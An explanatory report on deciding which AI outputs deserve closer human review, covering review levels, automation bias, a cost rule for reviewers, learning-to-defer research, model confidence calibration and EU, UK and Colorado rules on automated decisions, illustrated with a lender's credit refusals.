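# When AI outputs need closer human review: unreliable data, ambiguous inputs, persuasion, distrust and high stakes

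## What human review of AI outputs is, and what makes it closer

In human review of an AI output, a person checks a single thing that an AI system has produced, such as a score, a decision or a letter, and can accept, change or reject it. Organisations that use AI at any scale produce more outputs than their staff can check with equal care, so they need a rule for which ones to check more closely. The rule is usually based on conditions such as poor data, an unclear request or a large amount of money depending on the answer. Whether a condition justifies closer review depends on what the reviewer would do and how much time and money it would take.

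Consumer lending shows where people can review a system's decisions. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts, ten of them from lending institutions, about how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. An applicant fills in a form, and the bank's system combines the bank's own account data with a score from a credit agency. Front-desk staff then see a green light for approval, a red light for refusal, or a yellow light if the result is indecisive. Yellow-light applications go to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. These systems used fixed rules, not machine learning, although some of the staff called them AI. A person could step in at much the same points if a language model drafted the refusal.

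One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment easily covered the gap. But the rating system couldn't account for such a case. Its rules counted him as having no income, so it would reject him every time.

Front-desk staff could catch this refusal at data entry by noticing that the form has no field for severance pay. An analyst could catch it if the light came up yellow. But if a rule treats the income as zero, nothing in the file looks doubtful, so the light will probably be red, and somebody then has to question a result that looks clear. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an account of the same research by HIIG, the Berlin institute behind it, reports that front-desk staff have no authority over the decision when the data is clear, apart from exceptional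 cases. One adviser in that account recalled a mortgage for parents on parental leave that he would never have thought possible until a caseworker told him to process it by hand. After the refusal letter has gone out, the applicant can still complain, and an auditor may pull the file months later. Any of these people could put the refusal right if they had a reason to check it.

### Oversight and review

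Human oversight is a broader term than review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Because oversight is deliberate, a clerk who happens to notice an odd refusal is not carrying it out. An organisation has to assign people to the job and train them for it.

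Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become rarer or less severe, and they distinguish three levels of success, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Handover: a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as the analyst does on a yellow light.
2. Error detection: a person notices that an output is wrong and decides whether to override it, as somebody would have to do with the severance refusal.
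3. Synergy: people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, up to the point where person and AI together do better than either alone.

Synergy is a hard standard to meet because reviewers also make some decisions worse. An adviser told Züger and colleagues about credit staff who turn down a sound customer because the bank once had a default in the same sector. Such reviewers could overturn many bad approvals and still leave the bank with worse lending decisions than its rules alone would have produced.

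Checking single outputs is only part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues call it the real-time layer, and add a systemic layer (watching patterns across many outputs) and a compliance layer (enforcing legal and contractual duties). Their hiring example shows why one layer can't replace another. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, more of them for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower scores. A hiring manager who looks at one applicant may spot a garbled transcript, but a technician has to compare groups to find out that a whole group scores too low. Writing this down also exposed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

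In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four things an individual reviewer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (which includes being able to keep paying attention), and the intention to reduce the risk. The front-desk clerk with a red light on the screen may know exactly what is wrong but lack the power to change it. An analyst with two hundred files to review has the power but probably not the attention. If one of the four is missing, a more demanding form of review mostly adds work.

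### The levels of review, from no check to an independent decision

Closer review means moving to a more demanding level of checking. To compare the levels, suppose a lender's system makes 1,000 decisions a week, 30 of them are wrong, and each check takes four minutes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is the source of the four-minute figure, which is how long court staff typically spend on a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded.

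**Having no check** takes no staff time and catches no errors. Errors come to light through complaints, if at all, and an applicant who never learns why the bank refused him has little to base a complaint on. Having no check is still often sensible when a wrong output does little harm and is easy to undo.

In **sampling after the fact**, staff check a share of past decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives 10% as an example rate in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), and wants the sample to include different outcomes, approvals as well as refusals. For the invented lender, a 10% sample is 100 files, takes just under seven hours to check and contains, on average, three of the 30 errors. By the time staff check a file, the money may have gone out or the refused applicant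 may have gone elsewhere, so sampling does little for the individual case. It mainly measures the error rate, and does so slowly, because 100 files can't reliably distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 5%. A random sample can also turn up errors that nobody suspected.

In **a check of flagged cases**, a rule or model picks out doubtful outputs and a person checks them. Passing a case from the AI to a person is called deferral, and the bank's yellow light is deferral by a fixed rule. Sterz and colleagues describe a more refined version, in which the system proposes a set of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set holds only one answer, it takes effect automatically; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, having people choose within the set made the combined decisions more accurate. A single answer can still be wrong, because the chosen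 probability is less than 100%.

Deferral based on a system's stated confidence requires the system to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its actual accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. If only 60% of those answers are right, a rule that lets through every answer with 80% confidence or higher will pass far more errors than its designers planned for.

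The reviewers' workload at this level depends on how much gets flagged. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), a system handled eleven appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. It held six for a person to review before the decision took effect and sent the other five to a queue with 10% sampling. Holding all eleven would have been safer but would have saved the reviewers no work. At very large volumes, staff can't review even all the flagged cases. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

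The larger weakness is the cases that nobody flags. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that when AI "judges" assess the output of medical systems, selective routing works only if the first judge identifies which cases need escalation. The severance refusal is a case that this level of review misses. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases, since a system without an explicit mechanism for deferral may carry on even when its uncertainty is high.

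The quality of AI flags also varies with the kind of error. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI judges checked AI-generated product advertisements before people did. The AI had already flagged 91% of the scenes in which any reviewer found the product wrong, but reviewers themselves found most of the problems in the scripts. The 91% probably overstates how many product errors the AI catches, because reviewers could see the flags as they worked. A better test would have auditors who don't know the AI judge's verdict review a random sample of unflagged cases, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends.

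**Checking every case before it takes effect** means the lender pays for about 67 hours of review a week, close to two full-time staff, and every applicant waits. But all 30 errors come before a reviewer while they can still be corrected. Four minutes per case may be too little. EDPS points out that confirming a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. In the court experiment, participants had ten minutes per case, and any legal requirement they had not finished checking counted as satisfied. A real review queue with that default would approve whatever its reviewers didn't reach.

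A reviewer can look at a wrong output and still miss the error. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI-suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The problem also occurs outside medicine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The lender should therefore expect to catch only some of its 30 errors, possibly a small fraction.

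**Using two independent reviewers** doubles the work to about 133 hours. The EDPS reserves it for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings, and wants a documented way of settling disagreements. If each reviewer alone catches 60% of the errors, together they catch 84% when their misses are unrelated, but still only 60% when they miss the same errors.

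Two people who have read the AI's answer are less independent than they look. In the advertising study, two reviewers who worked with the AI's flags hidden differed widely in how many scenes they marked. When the one who had marked far fewer could see the flags, that reviewer's rate came close to the others'. The change may be partly real improvement and partly agreement with the AI. Replacing the second person with a second AI doesn't solve the problem, because no arrangement of models catches the errors they all share. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a test of a paediatric decision-support system in which panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model did.

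In some reviews, a person works through the case file and commits to a decision before seeing the AI's answer. The two decisions are then compared, and disagreements get a further look. This leaves little room for automation bias, because the reviewer has no recommendation to follow. It doesn't correct the reviewer's own prejudices, though, so a credit officer with a grudge against one sector will still refuse a customer from that sector.

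The organisation also loses most of the labour that the AI was meant to save, because the person does the whole job and the AI supplies a second opinion. This can still take less labour than two reviewers, so the levels are not strictly ordered by how much labour they need. A partial version that takes little labour is to test operators periodically without the system's support, as EDPS suggests, which shows whether they can still do the task unaided. Gaube and colleagues worry that they may not be able to, because people who rely on AI get less of the practice they need to oversee it.

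### Five conditions that call for closer review

Guidance for builders of AI systems tends to give the reasons for human review together. *RAIUC04-BP02 Identify human oversight opportunities*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, calls for review where the quality of inputs or outputs is harder to judge, and where expertise can help with consequential decisions. These reasons are separate, because how hard an output is to judge doesn't determine how much harm it would do if wrong.

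Five conditions come up as grounds for closer review:

- data of unknown or poor quality
- ambiguous inputs
- outputs that persuade, above all when the system tailors them to one person
- users who already distrust the system
- decisions with serious financial or legal consequences

Poor data and ambiguous inputs make errors more likely. If the "income" field on an application form doesn't specify whether it means one person's income or the household's, more of the resulting decisions will be wrong, and a reviewer could catch more errors in an hour of checking. But the reviewer needs information the system didn't have, such as a payslip or a phone call with the applicant, because rereading the same faulty record reveals little.

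Serious consequences make each error more harmful but don't change the number of errors. Even if a system is exactly as accurate on a mortgage as on a small overdraft, the lender has good reason to spend more time reviewing the mortgage.

Persuasion and distrust make reviewers less reliable. People already have difficulty telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems become more advanced, and In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* adds that the outputs are often persuasive. When the output is advice to a customer, the customer may be the only person who checks it. Distrust creates the opposite problem. Sterz and colleagues note that people with too little trust in a system, or too much confidence in themselves, override accurate outputs. Sending these reviewers more cases solves neither problem, and with distrust it may produce more wrongful rejections. The organisation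 would do better to change who checks the outputs, or what that person sees before deciding.

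## Working out whether a review is worth its cost

A review is worth its cost if, on average, it prevents more loss than it causes. The answer depends on five quantities:

- **r**, the error probability: the chance that the AI output is wrong
- **s**, the catch rate: the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects
- **f**, the wrongful override rate: the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or spoils
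- **L**, the loss: the cost of a wrong outcome that nobody corrects
- **k**, the review cost: what one review takes in time, money and delay

With no review, the expected loss per case is r × L. With a review, the organisation pays k whatever happens. It still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which occur with probability r × (1 − s). It also suffers new errors where the reviewer spoils a correct output, with probability (1 − r) × f. If a spoiled output costs as much as an uncaught error, the expected cost with a review is k + r × (1 − s) × L + (1 − r) × f × L. Review is the cheaper choice when this total is below r × L, which simplifies to:

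r × s × L > k + (1 − r) × f × L

The left side is the loss that the review prevents. The right side is the price of the review plus the damage it does.

Suppose a lender's AI system gets 5% of decisions wrong, and each wrong decision costs £2,000. A review costs £15, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but makes 1% of the correct decisions wrong. On average, reviewing a case prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £60 of losses. The errors that the reviewer introduces cost an average of 0.95 × 0.01 × £2,000 = £19 per case. Adding the £15 for the review brings the total cost to £34, so review saves an average of £26 per case.

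If the error probability doubles to 10%, the gain doubles to £120 and the cost falls slightly to £33, because the reviewer has fewer correct decisions to override wrongly. If the catch rate halves to 30%, the gain falls to £30, which is less than the review costs. If the wrongful override rate rises to 4%, the cost increases to £91, including £76 from new errors. That £76 exceeds the £60 gain, so the review would do harm even if the reviewer's time were free.

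In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads figures off invoices and bank statements. A figure deserves review when the chance that it is right falls below 1 − r_H − k/L, where r_H is the chance that it is still wrong after review, k is the cost of the review and L is the cost of a mistake. So a £15 check is never worth it for a £10 mistake, even if the figure is certainly wrong. The rule also means that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a form, because a wrong account number costs more than a wrong description.

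Lonkar's version needs care because r_H changes as the AI improves. In the lender's case r_H is 2.95%, and if that is treated as fixed, review appears to stop being worth its cost once the AI is right 96.3% of the time. The true break-even, calculated from s and f, is 97.1%.

### When the two kinds of mistake cost different amounts

A spoiled output and an uncaught error often have different costs. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender £2,000, while turning away a good customer costs it £200 in lost interest. A reviewer who checks approvals can catch £2,000 errors and can introduce only £200 ones. Even the reviewer who spoils 4% of correct decisions is now worth having, because the review prevents £60 of loss and costs £22.60.

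The opposite is true for refusals. Even the better reviewer, who wrongly overturns only 1% of correct refusals, prevents just £6 of loss per refusal checked, while the review costs £34 because each correct refusal overturned becomes a bad loan. A lender that considers only its own money would check approvals but not refusals.

That £200 leaves out the applicant's losses from a wrong refusal, such as those of the couple whose severance payment the rating system ignored. If the lender counts those losses too, and the full cost of a wrong refusal comes to more than about £1,130, checking refusals is also worth the money.

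### Why higher stakes can't rescue a poor reviewer

Adding a reviewer, a common response to high stakes, can increase losses, because L in the rule multiplies both the errors the reviewer catches and those the reviewer creates. If (1 − r) × f is larger than r × s, the reviewer creates more errors than they remove, and a larger L increases the resulting loss. For example, with the 4% override rate and a loss of £200,000 instead of £2,000, the review prevents £6,000 of loss per case but costs £7,615.

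A review does more good than harm only if the catch rate divided by the wrongful override rate, s/f, exceeds (1 − r)/r, where r is the AI's error probability. The catch rate must be more than 19 times the wrongful override rate when the error probability is 5%, and more than 199 times when it is 0.5%. The reviewer in the original example has a catch rate 60 times their wrongful override rate, so they do net harm once the AI's error probability drops below about 1.6%. A reviewer who was useful with last year's system may therefore do net harm with this year's if the new system makes fewer errors, even if the reviewer is as good as before.

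### The catch rate depends on time and on what the reviewer expects

The catch rate, meaning the chance that a reviewer corrects a real error the AI has flagged, can affect how much a review achieves. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) varies this rate in a simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. At 60%, reviewing only the cases the AI flags brings 17 jurisdictions to the simulation's target, and at 100% it brings 21. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises those figures to 24 and 27. In this combined arrangement, an error the reviewer fails to correct does more damage than one the AI fails to flag, because a flagged case gets no second check, while an unflagged case may still get ordinary review.

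The catch rate also depends on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of having found an existing error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, a missed error takes 600 minutes to sort out later, and one caught in time takes ten minutes to fix. Checking then saves time on average only if the error probability is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

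Above that point, the reviewer should keep looking until the chance that an output is released with an error has fallen to 0.85%. If 5% of outputs are wrong, this takes about nine minutes and catches 83% of the errors. If 10% are wrong, it takes about twelve minutes and catches 92%. The same share of outputs is released with errors in both cases, so a better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the final work until it is good enough to need no checking.

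This result requires the reviewer to know the error probability. In Lijo's model, when errors are common enough, a reviewer who believes that the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes per task at first, but later repairs turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error probability tenfold wastes only about seven minutes. Lijo concludes that it is better to be too suspicious than too trusting, but the model leaves out the possibility that a suspicious reviewer also overrules correct outputs, which could do much more damage than seven minutes of wasted checking.

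Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, which checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures, and 22.5% of briefs passed review with a wrong figure, up from none. The experiment doesn't provide direct evidence about people.

### How the five conditions change the calculation

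Each of the five conditions mainly affects one term of the rule. The last column of the table shows that term's break-even value in the lender's example, with the other terms kept at their starting values.

| Condition | Effect on the rule | Review pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Data of unknown or poor quality | Raises r or makes it unknown | r is above 2.9% |
| Ambiguous inputs | Raise r or make it unknown | r is above 2.9% |
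| Persuasive outputs | Lower s | s is above 34% |
| Users who distrust the system | Can raise f | f is below 2.4% |
| Serious consequences | Raise L | L is above £732 |

The review cost also has a break-even value, which is £41 here. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives such a ceiling for cases where a system can't narrow its answer to a single option.

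A condition can also change two terms at once. Poor data might double the lender's error probability to 10%, which strengthens the case for review, but also cut the share of errors caught from 60% to 15% if the reviewer has only the same faulty record. The gain is then £30 and the cost £33, so a review based only on that record isn't worth its cost.

Review stops being worth its cost if the catch rate falls from 60% to 34%, or if the wrongful override rate rises just from 1% to 2.4%. Most outputs are correct, so a small increase in the wrongful override rate affects many more cases than a small drop in the catch rate.

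### From rejecting a case to deferring it

Deciding whether to let an output through or send it to a person is an old problem in machine learning. The classical version is the **reject option**, which lets a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty. C. K. Chow showed in 1970 that the best policy is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering, r × L, exceeds that penalty. Chow's rule doesn't account for what happens to the case afterwards, so anyone who applies it to human review is assuming that the reviewer is always right.

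**Learning to defer** also counts the expert's own mistakes. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) defines the cost of deferring as the loss from the expert's errors plus a fee for asking. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20% of one kind of case and the expert is wrong on 25%. A reject rule with a low fee would send those cases to the expert, but a deferral rule would keep them with the AI.

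*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) traces the history of deferral. Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018 to make the human and the AI more accurate and fairer together. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a method for training the classifier and the deferral rule jointly, so that the AI can concentrate on cases where the person is weak. Joint training can be hard. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that finding the best linear classifier and deferral rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance in a practical amount of time. An organisation that buys its model usually can't retrain it anyway, but it can use "post-hoc" methods, which leave the model unchanged and only decide which outputs to pass to a person.

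These methods can allow for an expert who is better at some cases than at others. The simplest calculation uses one accuracy figure, a, for an expert who decides each case afresh and is equally reliable on all of them. For a yes-or-no decision, such a person catches a share a of the AI's errors and spoils a share 1 − a of its correct outputs. Putting those values into the cost rule gives a simple condition:

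(a − (1 − r)) × L > k

The reviewer has to be more accurate than the AI on the cases in question, by enough to cover the fee. For the lender, this means an accuracy above 95.75%. If an expert who is right 95% of the time replaces the decisions of a system that is also right 95% of the time, the lender pays the £15 fee without any gain in accuracy.

### A test of cost-aware deferral

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, compared rules for deciding which predictions to send to an expert, using a task with known answers. Their classifier uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assumed that a missed warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction is then worth reviewing once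 its chance of being wrong passes 1%, and a "warm" prediction only once that chance passes 33%.

On 1,208 test days, the classifier alone cost about 2.6 units a day. Adjusting its cut-off to raise the alarm more readily reduced this to 0.596 without any reviewers. Chow's rule, using the classifier's plain confidence, sent 31% of days to a perfect reviewer and reduced the cost further, to 0.416. Most of the saving was available without review, so an organisation for which one kind of error costs much more than the other should try adjusting the automatic cut-off before hiring reviewers.

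Yu and colleagues had also built a more elaborate score that combined six signals of likely error. It ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but it sent 44% of days to review and had a cost of 0.567, mainly because it had to estimate risks near the 1% threshold from few examples. The elaborate score beat plain confidence on six of 12 other classifiers. A simple recalibration of the confidence figures also won on six, so the extra signals had no clear advantage.

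The classifier was right on 93.05% of the days that the elaborate score sent to review, so 93.05% is the break-even accuracy for a reviewer. Without review, overall accuracy was 92.7%. In the simulation, a 90% accurate reviewer lowered it to 91.3%, and a 95% accurate reviewer raised it to 93.6%. The classifier was slightly more accurate on the flagged days than overall, presumably because the score selected days on which a miss would be expensive, whether or not the classifier was weak on them. An organisation that assumes its flagged cases are the ones the AI handles worst may require too little accuracy from its reviewers.

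When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time, deferral cost 1.563 a day, even with a rule that allowed for the reviewer's mistakes. That was less than the cost of using the unchanged classifier, but more than twice the cost of moving the cut-off.

**Review budget.** Yu and colleagues show that when reviewers can't take every case that would benefit, the best policy is to review cases in order of expected saving, highest first, until the budget runs out or the expected saving reaches zero. A budget should therefore be a ceiling, because a quota that forces staff to review exactly 30% of cases may include reviews that cost more than they save. Ranking is harder when many kinds of case share scarce reviewers, since the savings have to be comparable.

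**Shifted data.** Yu and colleagues then applied the classifier to ten other river stations without retraining it. It was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days, but relying on the classifier's confidence alone still sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. A separate check on whether the inputs resembled the training data flagged every day at every station. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, provided reviewers were perfect and unlimited. Under a fixed review quota, the check helped little because it flagged every day and so couldn't show which ones to review first. It could show that the new stations' data differed from the training data, a problem that local data is needed to fix.

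All of these reviewers were simulated and made mistakes at random. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on difficult cases, so deferral would look worse wherever those are the cases sent to them.

### Why the model's own confidence is an imperfect guide

The rule requires the probability of an error in the particular case, which a system's average error rate doesn't give. The obvious substitute is the confidence a language model states when asked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. It scored them by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875.

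Five of the 15 models did worse than that guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and put nearly all its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103 each, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. The test included questions that only someone who had been at a particular place could answer, so the scores may not carry over to loan decisions. But the scores vary too much between models for an organisation to assume that its own model's confidence is usable.

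A model's confidence scores can misstate how likely errors are, or they can rank decisions in the wrong order, and which failure matters more depends on the review policy. A lender that reviews every decision with an error probability above 2.9% needs those probabilities to match actual error rates, while one that reviews the 100 least certain decisions each week only needs the model to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

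*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen their calibration. Confidence can also fail to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. This is one narrow task, but on a task like it, a review queue sorted by confidence would do no better than a random sample.

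A good ranking of which outputs to check reduces reviewers' workload. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records and used each system's stated confidence to choose which audits a clinician should check. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its audits and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Choosing GPT-5.4 for its higher accuracy alone would therefore mean 96 extra reviews per 1,000 audits.

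Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that review produces the right answer 90% of the time. Under that assumption, no review policy in their study could exceed 90% reliability, however many cases it sent to clinicians. They also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still meet its target. An organisation can compare that rate with its own audited decisions.

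A reliable confidence signal can become unreliable when circumstances change. Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data from uncertainty caused by a changed context. Confidence based on the number of past observations handled missing data well. But when preferences drifted over time in a film-rating dataset, raising the confidence threshold made the accepted predictions less accurate as often as random selection did. A lender's system with this kind of signal would flag an unfamiliar type of applicant, but it would still assign high confidence to familiar types after a recession had changed how they repay.

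### When the error probability is unknown

An organisation with no reliable estimate of r can learn it only from reviewed cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) points out that accepting an output doesn't show whether it was right. If the first few reviews of a certain kind of case find no errors, the system may stop sending such cases to people, and the mistake may never be found. The paper's method starts from the highest error probability that fits the reviews so far, so it sends many cases to people early on and fewer as evidence accumulates. It also raises k as the backlog grows, since each new case in the queue delays the others. Like Chow's rule, it assumes that the experts are always right.

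A short run of error-free reviews is weak evidence that errors are rare. Lonkar calculates that showing an error probability below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 2,995 checked items, all error-free. By the same formula, the invented lender would need 103 error-free decisions in a row to show that its error probability is below 2.9%, the level at which review starts to be worth its cost. These figures assume that the checked items are independent. If all 103 decisions came from one branch, or from applicants with the same kind of employer, they would be much weaker evidence about the rest. AI judges can reduce the human work in such a test. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical experiments in which combining cheap AI judgments with selective human checks cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI.

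## Sorting decisions by their financial and legal consequences

An organisation can sort its decisions by their consequences before it knows how often its AI system gets them wrong. It needs to answer five questions about each kind of decision:

1. Does the decision have a legal effect on someone, or an effect that is about as serious?
2. How large could the loss be if the decision is wrong?
3. Who would bear that loss?
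4. Can the organisation undo the decision, and how quickly would it have to act?
5. Does the law require a person to take part, either before the decision takes effect or afterwards on request?

Where the law requires a human reviewer, the organisation has to provide one, even if, by the cost rule from the previous section, the review costs more than it saves. The organisation uses that rule to decide on any review beyond the legal minimum.

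The first four questions have very different answers for a small refund, a loan and a job:

| | Refusing a £30 refund | Refusing a loan | Dismissing an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or similar effect | Rarely | Yes, a serious effect | Yes, it ends a contract |
| Possible loss | £30 | Dearer credit, or a lost house purchase | Months of wages |
| Who bears it | The customer | Mostly the applicant | Mostly the employee |
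| Can it be undone? | Yes, by paying later | Only while the applicant still needs the loan | Only in part |

Wrongly refusing one £30 refund causes a small loss, but an AI system tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads the returns policy and refuses 10,000 such refunds, customers lose £300,000. The organisation should therefore estimate the loss from a repeated error as well as from a single one. Reviewers don't need to check every refund to find a repeated error, because even a small sample is likely to contain several examples.

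When an organisation wrongly refuses a loan or dismisses an employee, most of the loss never appears in its accounts. A policy based on those accounts will therefore give too little review to the decisions that hurt other people most.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR restricts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or "similarly significant" effects (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as a dismissal does. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Refusing a £30 refund will rarely qualify, since the sum is small and the customer can still claim it.

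EU data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation has to comply even if nobody objects. It may make a decision without human involvement only if this is necessary for a contract with the individual, EU or national law authorises it, or the individual gives explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the individual can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data, ethnicity or other sensitive data need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

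A lender may be able to use one of these exceptions to refuse loans automatically, but an employer would find it much harder to use one for dismissals. The employer would have to show that dismissing people without human involvement is necessary for the employment contract, or rely on consent, which employees who fear for their jobs can hardly give freely.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Having a clerk approve whatever the score implies therefore doesn't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, and the credit agency may have to comply with it too. An agency that sells scores needs to know how its customers use them, and a bank needs to find the step that determines the outcome, because the review has to happen there.

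The other ruling, in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025, requires an organisation to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If it considers them a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer. An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. Such an explanation could have helped the couple in the German bank's severance case. If they had learned that the system counted the man's income as zero, they would have known which document to send.

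Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for credit scoring, hiring and dismissal, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Except in a few cases, such as some biometric identifications, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each output. A lender could therefore buy a system that satisfies Article 14 and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR by letting it refuse loans without human involvement.

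The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 applies in the meantime.

### The UK's change from prohibition to safeguards

In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new articles cover much the same decisions as before. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes these as decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The old law largely prohibited such decisions, while the new law permits them with safeguards, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The organisation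 must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

A UK lender can therefore refuse a loan without anyone reviewing the application, as long as the applicant can get a person to review it afterwards. An EU lender can do this only if one of the three exceptions applies.

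The ICO's guidance is still a draft, published on 31 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on 29 May and the ICO expected to finish the guidance in the summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. The draft is the best available indication of how the ICO reads the new articles, but a review policy that relies on its details may need changing.

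### Colorado's and California's rules from January 2027

Colorado's SB26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers many decisions in which a person has the final say. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the act, lists the areas covered: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. In these areas, the act applies if an automated system "materially influences" a decision about someone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that, to meet this test, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act excludes some uses, including fraud prevention and identity checks.

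An organisation that uses a system covered by the act must tell people so. If the result goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". A refusal counts as an adverse outcome, and so can a price so high that the person effectively can't get the service.

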